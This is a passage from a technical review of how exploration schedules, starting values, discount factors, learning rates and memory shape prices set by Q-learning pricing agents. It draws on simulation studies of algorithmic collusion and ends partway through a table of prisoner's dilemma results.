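At the baseline this is 1 / (3 × 0.000004 × 3,375), or about 25. Calvano and colleagues use a slightly stricter count and get about 20. The table below applies the formula to other markets. Its last column shows how long the exploration rate takes to fall to 2% if the decay is slowed enough for each cell to get 25 visits.

| Market | Cells per agent | Random visits per cell at β = 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Periods needed for 25 visits |
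|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sellers, 15 prices | 3,375 | 25 | 1 million |
| 2 sellers, 50 prices | 125,000 | 0.67 | 37 million |
| 2 sellers, 100 prices | 1 million | 0.08 | 290 million |
| 2 sellers, 200 prices | 8 million | 0.01 | 2.3 billion |
| 3 sellers, 15 prices | 50,625 | 1.2 | 20 million |
| 4 sellers, 15 prices | 759,375 | 0.07 | 370 million |

Agents also visit cells by charging the price they rate best, but those visits cluster around the prices they already favour.

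The budget changes how we should read experiments with more sellers. Calvano and colleagues found that Δ fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, all at the same β. When they gave three sellers more opportunity to learn, by slowing the decay and lowering the learning rate to match, Δ rose to about 0.75. Poorer learning therefore accounts for roughly half of the drop from two sellers to three.

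### What happens with more prices

The same problem affects experiments with finer price grids. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs at each of four grid sizes, always for 2 million steps. The mean price index was 0.64 with 15 prices, 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. They conclude that coordination weakens because the same amount of exploration has to cover a larger table.

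The agents on the finest grids may have learned almost nothing. With 200 prices, each table has 8 million cells, so a run of 2 million steps leaves at least three quarters of them at their starting values, whatever the exploration schedule. The standard deviation of the results across pairs also fell from 0.13 with 15 prices to less than 0.003 with 100 or 200, which is suspicious because pairs with different histories would normally reach different results.

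The starting values may explain this. Suppose that, as in the 2020 experiment, each price's Q-value starts at the long-run profit from charging that price against a rival that prices at random. Under the demand formula, the price with the highest starting Q-value is then about 1.58, a price index of 0.23. This matches the results for 100 and 200 prices almost exactly. Most of these pairs were probably still charging close to the price that had the highest Q-value before training.

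Calvano and colleagues also tried 100 prices, but they let the agents train until their strategies stabilised. Δ was still around 0.70. If both sellers charge the same price, that corresponds to a price index of about 0.49, twice what Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found. The studies also differ in other ways. For example, the newer one restarted the agents from random prices every 10,000 steps. Even so, a low price on a fine grid after a short run is poor evidence that fine grids protect customers.

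### How starting values affect prices

Agents with 100 prices reached a Δ of 0.70 even though random exploration gave them less than a tenth of a visit per cell, which is puzzling. The starting values may again explain this. Calvano and colleagues describe their baseline values as neutral, yet the best price against a random rival earns about 0.31 per period, equivalent to a Δ of about 0.8, and is worth about 6.3 in the long run.

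When both agents charge the competitive price, each earns 0.223 per period, worth 4.46 in the long run. As an agent's estimate for that price falls towards 4.46, untried prices start to look better, so it switches to one of them. When both charge 1.78, each earns 0.322 per period, worth 6.44. This is higher than the starting value of every untried price, so the pair can stay there. An agent that has barely explored will therefore keep leaving low-profit outcomes until it reaches a profitable one. About 20 random visits per cell largely erase this effect at the baseline, but not on a large table.

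Calvano and colleagues tested other starting values, and Δ stayed above 0.70 in every case. It was lowest when the Q-values were set as if the rival always charged the competitive price or played grim trigger. When the researchers set every Q-value to the same very high number and switched off random exploration, the agents learned to collude almost perfectly.

Very high starting values make an agent try one price after another, because each earns less than the agent's estimate, until the estimates fall to realistic levels. But each estimate depends on what the rival was charging when the agent tried that price. Suppose one agent tries a modest price while its rival is charging even less. It earns little, so it lowers its estimate for that price. Later, both agents settle on a high price, and the modest price would now be a profitable undercut. The agent's estimate for the modest price is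 out of date, and without random exploration the agent may never try that price again.

The memoryless agents in the 2023 simulations reached high prices when they began with high starting values. Calvano and colleagues found the same in agents that had memory but gave almost no weight to future profit. Collusion could not have been an equilibrium in either case, so we should hesitate to call the near-perfect result from 2020 collusion, at least without a best-response test. When the researchers combined high starting values with random exploration in the memoryless case, prices moved closer to cost as random exploration played a larger part. They also note that Sutton and Barto's standard textbook warns against high starting values in environments that keep changing, which includes any market where the rival is also learning.

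In Calvano and colleagues' own comparison, the agents with memory may have explored too little. The 2023 runs with random exploration used β = 4 × 10⁻⁴, so exploration decayed a hundred times faster than in the 2020 baseline. A memoryless agent with 15 prices still tries each one at random about 170 times, which is plenty. If the same decay applied to the agents with one period of memory, as the description of the experiment suggests, they made only about a quarter of a random visit per cell on average. With so little exploration, the starting values probably contributed to the high profits that Calvano and colleagues attribute to genuine collusion.

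### Lock-in when exploration ends

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that, under certain conditions, a high price becomes permanent once agents stop experimenting. The conditions compare the profit from the high price with the Q-values of the alternatives when experimentation stops.

In the pricing game, suppose both agents have just charged 1.78, and 1.78 has the highest Q-value for each of them in that state. Each charges it again and earns 0.322, and its Q-value for 1.78 moves steadily towards the long-run value of 6.44. The Q-values for the other 14 prices stay frozen because the agent never charges them in this state. The pair will stay at 1.78 forever if, for both agents, every frozen Q-value is below both 6.44 and the current Q-value for 1.78. This holds even if the frozen Q-values are wrong. A cut to 1.66 might begin a plan worth 8.0, but if its Q-value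 is frozen at 6.40, neither agent will ever try it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the same process in their simulations. As exploration fades, the agents mostly visit a few states near the prices they have settled on. The Q-values for other states are still at their starting values or are based on only a few observations.

Chica and colleagues also prove that training can lead agents to meet these conditions, both when their tables start with random values and when they start with all zeros. Starting with zeros is the opposite of starting with very high values. Any price above cost earns something, so the first price an agent tries in a state immediately looks better than all the untried ones.

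In an extreme case, two agents start with all their estimates at zero and experiment for only two periods, choosing at random among 15 prices. The chance that both pick 1.78 in both periods is 1 in 50,625. If they do, each agent's estimate for charging 1.78 after both charged 1.78 becomes 0.15 × 0.322 = 0.048, while the estimate for every other price in that state is still zero. Once experimentation stops, both agents charge 1.78 forever. Undercutting would be profitable, but their estimates don't reflect this because neither agent has tried it.

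Chica and colleagues use a similar argument to set a lower limit on the probability of lock-in. They consider a single path, in which every seller charges the high price in every period of experimentation. The probability of this path falls extremely fast as experimentation gets longer. With two sellers and 15 prices, a crude version of the limit is about 3 in 10²⁴ after ten periods. The theorem therefore proves that lock-in can happen but gives very little indication of how often it does. The true probability may be far higher, since many other paths could also lead to lock-in.

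The proof also applies to the competitive price, so agents can get stuck there too, and chance events during exploration determine which price they end up with. Chica and colleagues accept that this kind of lock-in is spurious collusion as the 2023 paper defines it. They identify other Q-tables that make agents punish deviations. Some of these produce grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if agents are patient enough.

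### Experiments that happen at the same time

Agents can also misjudge a price they have tried if their rival was experimenting in the same period. In the two-price market of Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, for example, suppose two memoryless agents that maximize only current profit both charge the low price and earn 0.223 each. Each previously tried the high price while the other charged the low one and earned 0.118, so it estimates that the high price earns 0.118.

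Now both happen to try the high price in the same period, and each earns 0.338. With a learning rate of 0.5, each agent's estimate for the high price rises from 0.118 to 0.228. This is just above 0.223, so both now prefer the high price. Each agent attributes the profit to its own price, although the profit also depended on its rival trying the high price.

The mistake can persist because estimates take time to change. If only one agent later tries the low price, it earns 0.368, but its estimate for that price rises only from 0.223 to 0.296, still below its estimate of about 0.338 for the high price. Longer random exploration would have prevented the mistake, because against a rival that picks both prices equally often, the low price earns 0.296 on average and the high price 0.228.

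Xavier Lambin's *Less than meets the eye* (2024) argues that simultaneous experiments, combined with this kind of inertia, produce both the high prices and the apparent punishment of price cuts that Calvano and colleagues attribute to collusion. In his account, the punishment does not cause the high prices. Lambin finds that high prices can emerge quickly even among memoryless agents that care only about current profit, so retaliation isn't necessary for them. Retaliation may still matter among patient agents with memory, whose prices in the 2020 and 2023 experiments depended strongly on how much they valued the future.

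If simultaneous experiments are the problem, it should help to have agents experiment at different times. One agent can start training only after the other has largely finished exploring, which is called staggered entry, or the agents can take turns. In the example above, an agent that experiments alone always earns 0.118 from the high price and 0.368 from undercutting, so it estimates both profits correctly. Calvano and colleagues point out that each agent's random prices also make the market noisier and harder for its rival to learn, and taking turns removes this problem too. But staggering can only correct mistaken estimates. If the rival retaliates against undercutting, a newcomer may correctly learn that high prices are more profitable.

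### Random exploration or logit exploration

Researchers call the random exploration described so far ε-greedy. The main alternative is logit exploration, also known as softmax or Boltzmann exploration, which Chica and colleagues use in their model. It favours prices with higher Q-values:

probability of price a = exp(Q(a)/T) / sum of exp(Q(a′)/T) over all prices a′

T is called the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice almost random, and as T approaches zero the agent always picks the price it rates best.

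Suppose an agent chooses between two prices, rating the first at 6.44 and the second at 6.40. At a temperature of 0.1, it picks the second price 40% of the time. If it rates the second price at 5.50 instead, it picks that price about once in 12,000 periods. An ε-greedy agent with an exploration rate of 10% would pick the second price 5% of the time in both cases.

Logit exploration therefore loses little profit testing prices that look bad. This helps if the estimates are right, but in lock-in a good price has a low estimate, and a logit agent rarely tests it again. Lowering the temperature too fast can make this worse. Calvano and colleagues suggest that this kept agents from learning properly in Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 experiments, an early study in which Q-learners kept prices high even without memory.

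Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, worked out whether memoryless agents end up cooperating or defecting when they explore enough and then gradually stop experimenting. The outcome depends on an exact formula linking the learning rate to the payoffs. According to Chica and colleagues' summary of the result, agents using logit exploration can learn to cooperate only if they learn fast enough.

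The two-price example suggests why the learning rate matters. At a rate of 0.5, both agents came to prefer the high price after they happened to experiment at the same time just once. At the baseline rate of 0.15, the same coincidence would raise their estimate for the high price only from 0.118 to 0.151, and both would stay at the low price. In this example, the learning rate must exceed about 0.48 for one simultaneous experiment to change their preference. This threshold doesn't come from Dolgopolov's formula, which has to account for how often each experiment happens.

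### Which schedule to use

The designer should first check how many times random exploration will visit each cell. With fewer than about 20 visits per cell, the final prices may depend heavily on the starting values. In that case, the designer can slow the decay of the exploration rate or, if that takes too long, use fewer prices. Starting values should be moderate, because very high values make agents explore in lockstep and zeros make them stick with the first price they try.

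Exploration should continue for as long as the agents are learning. A reasonable plan is to lower the exploration rate to about 1%, hold it there for a million periods or so, and then freeze the strategies. This gives each agent hundreds of chances to test every one-period price cut. If the agents take turns exploring during this phase, each one learns what a cut earns when its rival isn't experimenting. ε-greedy exploration suits this phase better than logit because it keeps testing prices with low estimated values. The plan combines findings from several markets, so the designer still has to check whether it works in a new one.

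It also assumes that one person sets the schedule for every agent. Firms that choose their own schedules may explore more or less for strategic reasons. *Algorithmic collusion under competitive design* (2025) finds that this makes collusion harder to sustain.

### How to recognise an artefact of the schedule

The fact that agents' strategies have stopped changing is weak evidence that the outcome is stable. Calvano and colleagues ended a session once strategies had gone 100,000 periods without a change, and they acknowledge that this happened only when experimentation was nearly over. In an average session in the middle of their grid, where β is 10⁻⁵, an agent makes only about 35 random choices during those 100,000 periods, far too few to test a strategy that covers 225 states.

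A better check is to restart exploration after the agents have settled. The designer turns learning back on, sets the exploration rate to a constant 1% for a million periods, then turns both off and measures prices again. If prices have dropped and stay low, the earlier outcome depended on the agents stopping exploration too soon. Repeating the test at 10% gives the agents a realistic chance of finding longer deviations.

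It is important to measure prices only after exploration is off again, because random pricing distorts the average in both directions. Two agents that price entirely at random charge about 1.70 on average, a price index of 0.5, even though they aren't coordinating. In a colluding pair, experiments set off brief price wars that lower the average. If both agents explore at 1%, one of them experiments in about 2% of periods. If prices then take five to seven periods to recover, the pair spends 10–14% of its time away from its usual prices.

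The designer should also repeat the whole training run with a decay ten times slower and with different starting values. An outcome that changes with the starting values is an artefact of too little learning. If prices stay high in all of these runs and the best-response gain is close to zero, more exploration will probably not help customers and could even make things worse, as it did in the market with three sellers.

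## Choosing the discount factor, learning rate and length of training

The threat of a price war next period deters an agent from undercutting now only if the agent gives future profit enough weight, so lowering the discount factor δ may make agents compete. The discount factor also affects how fast Q-learners learn, which can change prices even where threats play no part.

The theory of threats gives a benchmark for the baseline market. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925, and each would answer an undercut by charging the competitive price forever. A seller that stays at 1.925 earns 0.338 every period. If it cuts its price to 1.66, it earns 0.412 once and 0.223 in every later period. The cut does not pay if

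0.338 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.412 + δ × 0.223 / (1 − δ)

This holds for any δ above about 0.39, and Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 0.40. A lower δ is enough to sustain a lower price, because undercutting it gains less. At a price of 1.78, the same threat works for any δ above 0.25.

### What happens to prices as patience falls

Calvano and colleagues varied the discount factor δ and kept the other baseline settings fixed. As δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain Δ dropped smoothly from over 0.80 to 0.16. The price grid alone can produce a Δ of 0.12, so agents with δ = 0.35 were pricing almost competitively.

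The drop began well above the threshold of 0.40. Even at δ = 0.35, the threat of permanent competitive pricing could sustain a price of 1.85, where Δ is about 0.97. Q-learners evidently need a much higher δ to reach high prices than an equilibrium requires.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, used this effect to generate a test set of both competitive and supracompetitive pairs. They trained 1,800 pairs in the same market at discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. For each pair, they traced the path of prices from every possible state and measured how many paths passed through a single state. Such a bottleneck is typical of collusive equilibria, where prices go through a price war before they recover. More profitable pairs had stronger bottlenecks, and this relationship was stronger at higher discount factors. This fits the idea that patient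 agents rely on punishment, though a bottleneck does not prove that undercutting is unprofitable.

The theory of threats cannot explain two other features of the curve. Δ rises slightly again below δ = 0.35, although agents that ignore the future have no reason to fear retaliation. Δ also falls very close to δ = 1, where threats should work best.

### How the discount factor changes the speed of learning

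Calvano and colleagues trace both oddities to the weight that new information gets. Suppose an agent keeps charging the same price, earns π each time, and rates that price best. The update rule then simplifies to

new Q = old Q + α(1 − δ) × [π / (1 − δ) − old Q]

The estimate moves towards its long-run value, π / (1 − δ), by a fraction α(1 − δ) of the remaining distance each period. The learning rate α is only part of that fraction. With α fixed at 0.15, the discount factor makes an enormous difference:

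| δ | α(1 − δ) | Periods to close half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 0.0975 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.0075 | 92 |
| 0.99 | 0.0015 | 462 |
| 0.999 | 0.00015 | 4,621 |

When the discount factor δ is low, an estimate depends mostly on the last few observations. While the rival is still exploring, those observations largely reflect whatever price it happened to charge, so the agent learns poorly. When δ is high, estimates barely move and are also noisier. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) cites a result that the variance of the estimates grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − δ), which makes it 50 times larger at δ = 0.999 than at 0.95. The profit from a single price cut is the same at both values, so it is much harder to detect at 0.999.

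The δ curve therefore mixes two effects, a change in incentives and a change in learning speed. A designer could separate them by adjusting α so that α(1 − δ) stays constant. If δ falls from 0.95 to 0.35, keeping the product at 0.0075 means lowering α from 0.15 to about 0.0115. Exploration would then need to last far longer, because 20 updates at that learning rate leave 79% of the starting value.

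The right value of δ depends on how often prices change as well as on how much a firm cares about the future. A firm that discounts profit by 5% a year and sets prices hourly has a δ of about 0.999994, far into the range where Q-learning breaks down. An agent that sets prices hourly with a δ of 0.95 gives profit one day ahead a weight of 0.29 and profit one week ahead almost none. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* avoids the choice by using average-reward learning, which maximises profit per period and has no discount factor. But a designer who uses this method can no longer discourage collusion by making the agents less patient.

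A low discount factor (δ) also has drawbacks. An agent with a δ of 0.35 will plan badly for stock levels or customer loyalty, and on a shared fishing ground it will have little reason to limit its catch.

### Q-learners and people in the same dilemma

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, varied both patience (the discount factor δ) and the reward for cooperation. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 25 if both defect. A lone defector earns 50 and the other player earns 12. The reward R for joint cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. They trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners for each combination of δ and R, with one period of memory, a learning rate of 0.15 and about 20 random visits per cell. They compared these pairs with people in laboratory experiments, where δ was the probability that the game would continue for another round.

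| δ | R = 32: Q-learners / people | R = 40: Q-learners / people | R = 48: Q-learners / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0.4% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.90 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

The discount factor, δ, strongly affected cooperation, and Q-learners again needed a higher value than theory requires. With a reward of 40, grim trigger is an equilibrium for any δ above 0.40, and win-stay-lose-shift for any δ above 0.67. At δ = 0.75, people cooperated 60% of the time and Q-learners almost never did. The comparison slightly favours the Q-learners, because their figures were measured after training, while the figures for people include rounds in which people were still learning.

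Cooperation among Q-learners fell from 66% to 60% when δ rose from 0.90 to 0.95 at the highest reward. Kasberger and colleagues found that more agents had learned a strategy of cooperating only after both players defected. Two such agents alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection, so they cooperate half the time. The drop reflects this change in strategy, which the average cooperation rate alone doesn't show, and is unrelated to the breakdown of learning near δ = 1.

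More exploration strengthened the effect of patience. With about 1,000 random visits per cell instead of 20, cooperation at δ = 0.95 rose from 55% to 85% for a reward of 40, and from 60% to 91% for a reward of 48. At δ = 0.90 and a reward of 40, it fell from 39% to about 20%. It also fell at δ = 0.95 with a reward of 32, from 38% to 8%. With that reward, a defector gains 18 and loses only 7 from one round of joint defection afterwards, so a brief punishment cannot deter it. A designer who lowers δ to discourage coordination should therefore also let agents explore more. But when patience and the reward for coordination are both high, extra exploration can increase coordination.

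### Why memoryless agents end up competing

Agents without memory cannot punish anyone, yet their behaviour still depends on the discount factor δ. In one prisoner's dilemma experiment in Zhang Xu and Wei Zhao's *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, memoryless agents cooperated much less at a δ of 0.01 than at 0.99, except when defecting gained them very little. A rise in prices with δ is therefore not enough to show that agents rely on threats.

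Their main result is about memoryless agents that never stop exploring. Without exploration, two agents can get stuck at any price they share, as in the lock-in that Chica and colleagues describe. With a small, constant exploration rate, a single exploratory move by one agent can free them from any of these prices except the competitive one. Leaving the competitive price takes at least two exploratory moves at once.

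This difference matters more as exploration becomes rarer. At an exploration rate of 10⁻⁵, a given agent explores about once in 100,000 periods, while both explore in the same period about once in 10 billion. Xu and Zhao prove that as the rate approaches zero, the share of time the agents spend away from the competitive outcome also approaches zero.

Sellers undercutting each other until they reach the lowest price is only part of the explanation. Suppose two sellers have no production costs, buyers pay up to 1, and everyone buys from the cheaper seller. If both charge the same price, they split the market. Let the learning rate α be 0.15 and the discount factor δ be 0.8.

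Both agents start at 0.8, where each earns 0.4 per period, worth 2.0 in the long run. One of them tries 0.7 and wins the whole market. Its new observation is 0.7 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 2.3, which raises its estimate for 0.7 from, say, 1.98 to 2.03. It now prefers 0.7 and keeps charging it. The other agent sells nothing, so its estimate for 0.8 shrinks by 3% each period until another price looks better. It moves from price to price until it undercuts 0.7, and the first agent then loses its sales.

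The undercutting stops when an agent reaches a price that it overrates. Suppose its estimate for a price of 0.2 is 1.5. Winning the whole market at 0.2 forever is worth only 1.0, so the estimate falls even though the agent is winning. Eventually a higher price looks better, and the agent switches to it. Its rival, which has been selling nothing, also raises its price. Xu and Zhao call this a bilateral rebound, and a new round of undercutting follows it.

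Prices can cycle like this, but the estimates do not return to their earlier values. An agent abandons a price only after its estimate for that price has fallen. If nothing pushed the estimates back up, each cycle would remove some of their excess, until at least one agent's estimates for all higher prices were below its estimate for the competitive price. That agent would then stay at the competitive price, and its rival would follow.

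Exploration can push the estimates back up. Suppose both agents are at 0.8 again, and one happens to try 0.2. It earns 0.2 instead of 0.4, but its new observation is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.8, because the update is calculated as if the agent will go back to its best price afterwards. If its estimate for 0.2 had fallen to 1.2, it now rises to 1.29. The value of 1.8 is fair for charging 0.2 once, but it greatly overstates the value of charging 0.2 repeatedly. With a higher δ, the observation for the bad price includes a larger share of the best price's value.

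### How long the long run is

Exploration thus moves the agents both towards the competitive outcome and away from it. Xu and Zhao approximate the process by a random walk with L steps between the start and the competitive outcome. Each exploratory move takes the agents one step forward with probability p, one step back with probability q, or leaves them where they are. If p and q differ, the expected number of moves needed is

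H = L / (p − q) + q / (p − q)² × [(q / p)^L − 1]

If they are equal, it is L(L + 1) / (2p).

A walk of 20 steps takes about 180 exploratory moves when the forward probability is 0.3 and the backward probability is 0.2, 840 when both are 0.25, and about 99,500 when the forward probability is 0.2 and the backward probability is 0.3. Doubling the length to 40 steps raises the 180 to 380 and the 99,500 to over 330 million. Once backward steps are more likely than forward ones, the number of moves grows exponentially with the length of the walk.

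Xu and Zhao estimated L, p and q from simulations of two sellers with identical products and 100 possible prices. They set the exploration rate at 10⁻¹⁰ and skipped the quiet stretches between exploratory moves by calculating their effect directly. The random walk explained over 99% of the variation in convergence times on a logarithmic scale. Their fitted equations for two agents that explore at random are

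L = exp(−2.154 − 1.563 × ln[α(1 − δ)])

p = 0.037 + 0.347αδ

q = 0.031 + 0.609αδ

A higher δ makes the walk longer, because it shrinks α(1 − δ), and it also makes backward steps more likely, because it raises αδ. With α at 0.15, these equations give roughly the following:

| δ | Length of the walk | Forward probability | Backward probability | Exploratory moves per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 | 0.055 | 0.063 | 250 |
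| 0.50 | 7 | 0.063 | 0.077 | 600 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 0.076 | 0.100 | 35,000 |
| 0.90 | 82 | 0.084 | 0.113 | several trillion |
| 0.95 | 243 | 0.086 | 0.118 | more than 10³⁰ |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond what the researchers could simulate, so only their rough scale is meaningful. Even in the middle row, with an exploration rate of 10⁻⁵, 35,000 exploratory moves take 3.5 billion periods, or about 400,000 years of hourly prices. In practice, memoryless agents can keep prices high for as long as anyone uses them, even though they are guaranteed in theory to compete eventually.

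### Why a lower learning rate can help or hurt

Lowering α in this model makes the walk longer because the agent learns less from each period, but it also makes backward steps rarer because a failed experiment inflates the estimate for a bad price by less. At δ = 0.75, the fitted equations give roughly 35,000 exploratory moves at an α of 0.15, 600,000 at 0.10 and 10 million at 0.05, then about 200,000 at 0.02 and 300,000 at 0.01.

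The sudden drop occurs because forward steps become more likely than backward ones once αδ falls below about 0.023. This happens when α is below about 0.03 at δ = 0.75, and below about 0.024 at δ = 0.95. Xu and Zhao confirmed the up-and-down pattern in simulations at δ = 0.75. At δ = 0.5 and 0.25, they found that a lower learning rate always slowed convergence, because the walk is still short when forward steps become more likely.

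Experiments on agents with memory give no simple rule either. In the 2020 sweep by Calvano and colleagues, profits tended to be highest when agents learned slowly and explored for a long time. But in the conditions most favourable to cooperation in Kasberger and colleagues' experiments (δ at 0.90 or 0.95 and R at 40 or 48), about 70% of agents always defected at a learning rate of 0.05, compared with about 20% at rates of 0.10 and above.

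That difference may come from the starting values. The Q-values in this experiment started at about half the lowest possible long-run payoff. After 20 updates at a learning rate of 0.05, an estimate still retains 36% of its starting value, compared with 4% at a rate of 0.15. Slow learners with a fixed exploration budget may not have finished learning. Across all their settings for agents with one period of memory, Kasberger and colleagues found that raising the learning rate by 0.1 increased cooperation by only about one percentage point. When they included agents with longer memories, raising it reduced cooperation.

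A designer therefore has little reason to use α to control prices. It's more useful to choose a rate that lets each estimate reflect the available exploration, then repeat the run at half and double that rate.

### Barring unprofitable experiments

Xu and Zhao attribute the damage to failed experiments, so they tested agents that avoid them. In some runs an agent explored only among prices that would have earned it more that period than its current price, given what its rival was charging. In others it tried only the best response, or did not explore at all. The table shows convergence times across all the learning rates they tried, with the first agent exploring at random throughout.

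| How the second agent explored | Median number of exploratory moves | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,700 | 6.1 billion, and 7% of settings did not converge |
| Only among profitable prices | 700 | 93,000 |
| Only the best response | 57 | 5,100 |
| Not at all | 2,100 | 140,000 |

Restricting just one of the two agents made forward steps more likely than backward ones. The main benefit is avoiding extremely long runs. When the second agent did not explore, the median run was no shorter than with two random explorers, but the worst case was tens of thousands of times shorter. This supports staggering the agents' entry.

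In a simulation, a designer can work out which prices are profitable because they know the profit formula and the rival's price. A firm in a real market would have to estimate both. The restriction also no longer makes sense if agents have memory, because a price cut that is profitable this period may lose money once the rival retaliates.

### How far the theorem reaches

Xu and Zhao's theorem covers games with two players and a single competitive equilibrium, in which the player with the less competitive action always gets the same minimum payoff. These games include the prisoner's dilemma, first-price and second-price auctions, and markets in which the cheaper of two identical products takes all sales. The theorem does not cover the baseline market, because its products differ and the seller with the higher price keeps some customers. Xu and Zhao cover markets like the baseline in a companion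 paper.

The theorem allows agents to try bad-looking actions less often than others, but only by a factor that stays bounded as exploration becomes rarer. Logit exploration violates this condition because lowering the temperature makes the probability of the worst-looking actions fall much faster than that of the rest. Dolgopolov shows that cooperation can survive in the long run under logit exploration. Counterfactual updating, by contrast, leads to the competitive outcome in these games even without exploration.

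Persistent exploration alone does not guarantee competition among agents whose memory lets them retaliate, and this is the most important limit on its effect. Meylahn and Schäfer studied Q-learners that remembered one period and never stopped exploring as they played prisoner's dilemma games. Such agents keep moving between strategies, so the researchers measured how much time they spent on each. In many of the games, the agents cooperated most of the time, usually through win-stay-lose-shift.

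To predict when cooperation dominates, Meylahn and Schäfer compared how easily chance events can knock agents out of win-stay-lose-shift and out of permanent defection. For each strategy they took the state in which the two actions have the closest Q-values, since a reversal is most likely there. For very low exploration rates, their condition simplifies to

δ > (T + P − R − S) / (R − P)

Here T is the payoff for defecting alone, S the payoff for cooperating while the other player defects, R the reward when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. In the experiment by Kasberger and colleagues, the threshold for the discount factor is 0.65 when the reward is 48. When the reward is 40, the threshold is above 1, so no discount factor is high enough. More exploration raises the threshold. With an exploration rate of 10%, the full formula gives a threshold of 0.84 for a reward of 48.

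In the two-price market of Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 41% of pairs ended in win-stay-lose-shift after exploration had faded. The same formula gives a threshold there of (0.368 + 0.223 − 0.338 − 0.118) / (0.338 − 0.223), or about 1.17. Win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium in that market at δ = 0.95, but the formula predicts that agents would spend more time defecting if they kept exploring. The rule is a heuristic, and the simulations that support it used discount factors of at most 0.85 and exploration rates of 10–20%. It classified those cases well, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and giving the same answer every time scores at most 0.5.

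### When to stop training

Calvano and colleagues stopped each session after 100,000 unchanged periods. Sessions took about 400,000 periods when agents explored little and several million when they explored a lot. Xu and Zhao's results show why this rule can end a session at a temporary outcome. When exploration is rare, agents stay at each resting point until the next exploratory move. At an exploration rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance that neither agent explores for 100,000 periods is about 14%, so a pair can meet the rule at a high price that it would later have left.

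A longer waiting period does not solve the problem if exploration fades. Kasberger and colleagues required 100 million unchanged rounds, a thousand times as many as the 2020 rule, because their agents with the longest memories and the most exploration took a long time to settle. At their baseline settings, however, each agent's table has only eight cells and exploration practically ends within about 20,000 rounds, so the agents try almost nothing new during nearly all of the wait.

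Meylahn and Schäfer used a more informative check, in which they kept exploration constant and ran each setting for 200 million periods from ten different sets of starting Q-values. One set was very high, one was very low, three matched the known equilibria, and five were random. They accepted a result only if the share of time spent on each main strategy differed by less than five percentage points across all ten runs. A temporary outcome would usually fail this test, because the runs would still differ depending on where they started.

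Their check takes more computation as agents become more patient. At δ = 0.85, many settings were already close to failing it after 200 million periods, and the researchers did not go higher in their main simulations. Low learning and exploration rates caused the same difficulty. A designer who uses the baseline δ of 0.95 can expect some runs never to pass.

In that case, the designer can lower δ until the runs agree, provided the task doesn't depend on long-term planning. Otherwise, the prices at the end of training come from an unfinished learning process, and the designer needs to know how long they will last. If a firm deploys the agents without further learning, customers will pay those prices even if more training would have lowered them. If the agents keep learning, the designer should continue the simulation for as many periods as the agents will be in use and measure what customers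 pay over that time.

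## Choosing what agents remember and observe

An agent that cannot recall its rival's last move cannot punish a price cut, so removing memory should lower prices to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues found roughly this in 2020. Agents with no memory (k = 0) reached a profit gain Δ only slightly above the 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce, compared with 0.85 for agents that remembered one period.

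Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found contrary evidence in an older experiment, reported in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*. Their Q-learners chose how much to sell, and selling less raised the market price. The agents generally learned to hold back output, even when they could not punish each other. Calvano and colleagues point out that agents with no memory that cared only about current profit held back even more than patient agents with memory.

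### Why memoryless agents sometimes keep prices high

When two agents have no memory, the competitive outcome is the only equilibrium, because neither can react when the other undercuts its price. So if either charges a price above the competitive level, at least one of them has missed a more profitable choice.

Agents can settle into fixed behaviour without being in equilibrium, even though each then faces an unchanging rival, to which a Q-learner would be expected to find the best response. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) shows this for two memoryless agents that play a prisoner's dilemma and hardly ever explore. Their learning rate is 1, so each estimate equals the last payoff from that action. As before, R is the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone.

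Suppose both agents defect, and each last earned S from cooperating. If only one tries cooperating, it earns S again and goes back to defecting. If both happen to try it in the same period, each earns R, and both keep cooperating.

A single exploratory defection is enough to end cooperation. Suppose agent A defects while B cooperates. A earns T and B earns S, so both now prefer to defect. When both defect, A earns P, which is less than the R it last got from cooperating, so it tries cooperating again. B is still defecting, so A earns S and B earns T, and both prefer to defect again. After one more period of joint defection, both rate cooperation at S and defection at P, so they keep defecting.

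With ε-greedy exploration, two experiments in the same period are far rarer than one, so the agents end up defecting whatever the payoffs. Logit exploration changes this because agents rarely try actions that look bad. To a defecting agent, cooperation looks worse by P − S. To a cooperating agent, defection looks worse by R − P. Starting cooperation takes two experiments of the first kind and ending it takes one of the second, so as the temperature approaches zero, the agents end up cooperating if

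R − P > 2(P − S)

In the two-price market of Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, the left side is 0.115 and the right side is 0.210, so these agents would settle on the low price.

Waltman and Kaymak then ran simulations with lower learning rates and exploration that faded over 500,000 periods. The table shows how many runs out of 50 ended in cooperation.

| Payoffs (S, P, R, T) | Prediction for logit | Logit, α = 0.05 / 0.2 / 0.5 / 1 | ε-greedy, α = 0.05 / 0.2 / 0.5 / 1 |
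|---|---|---|---|
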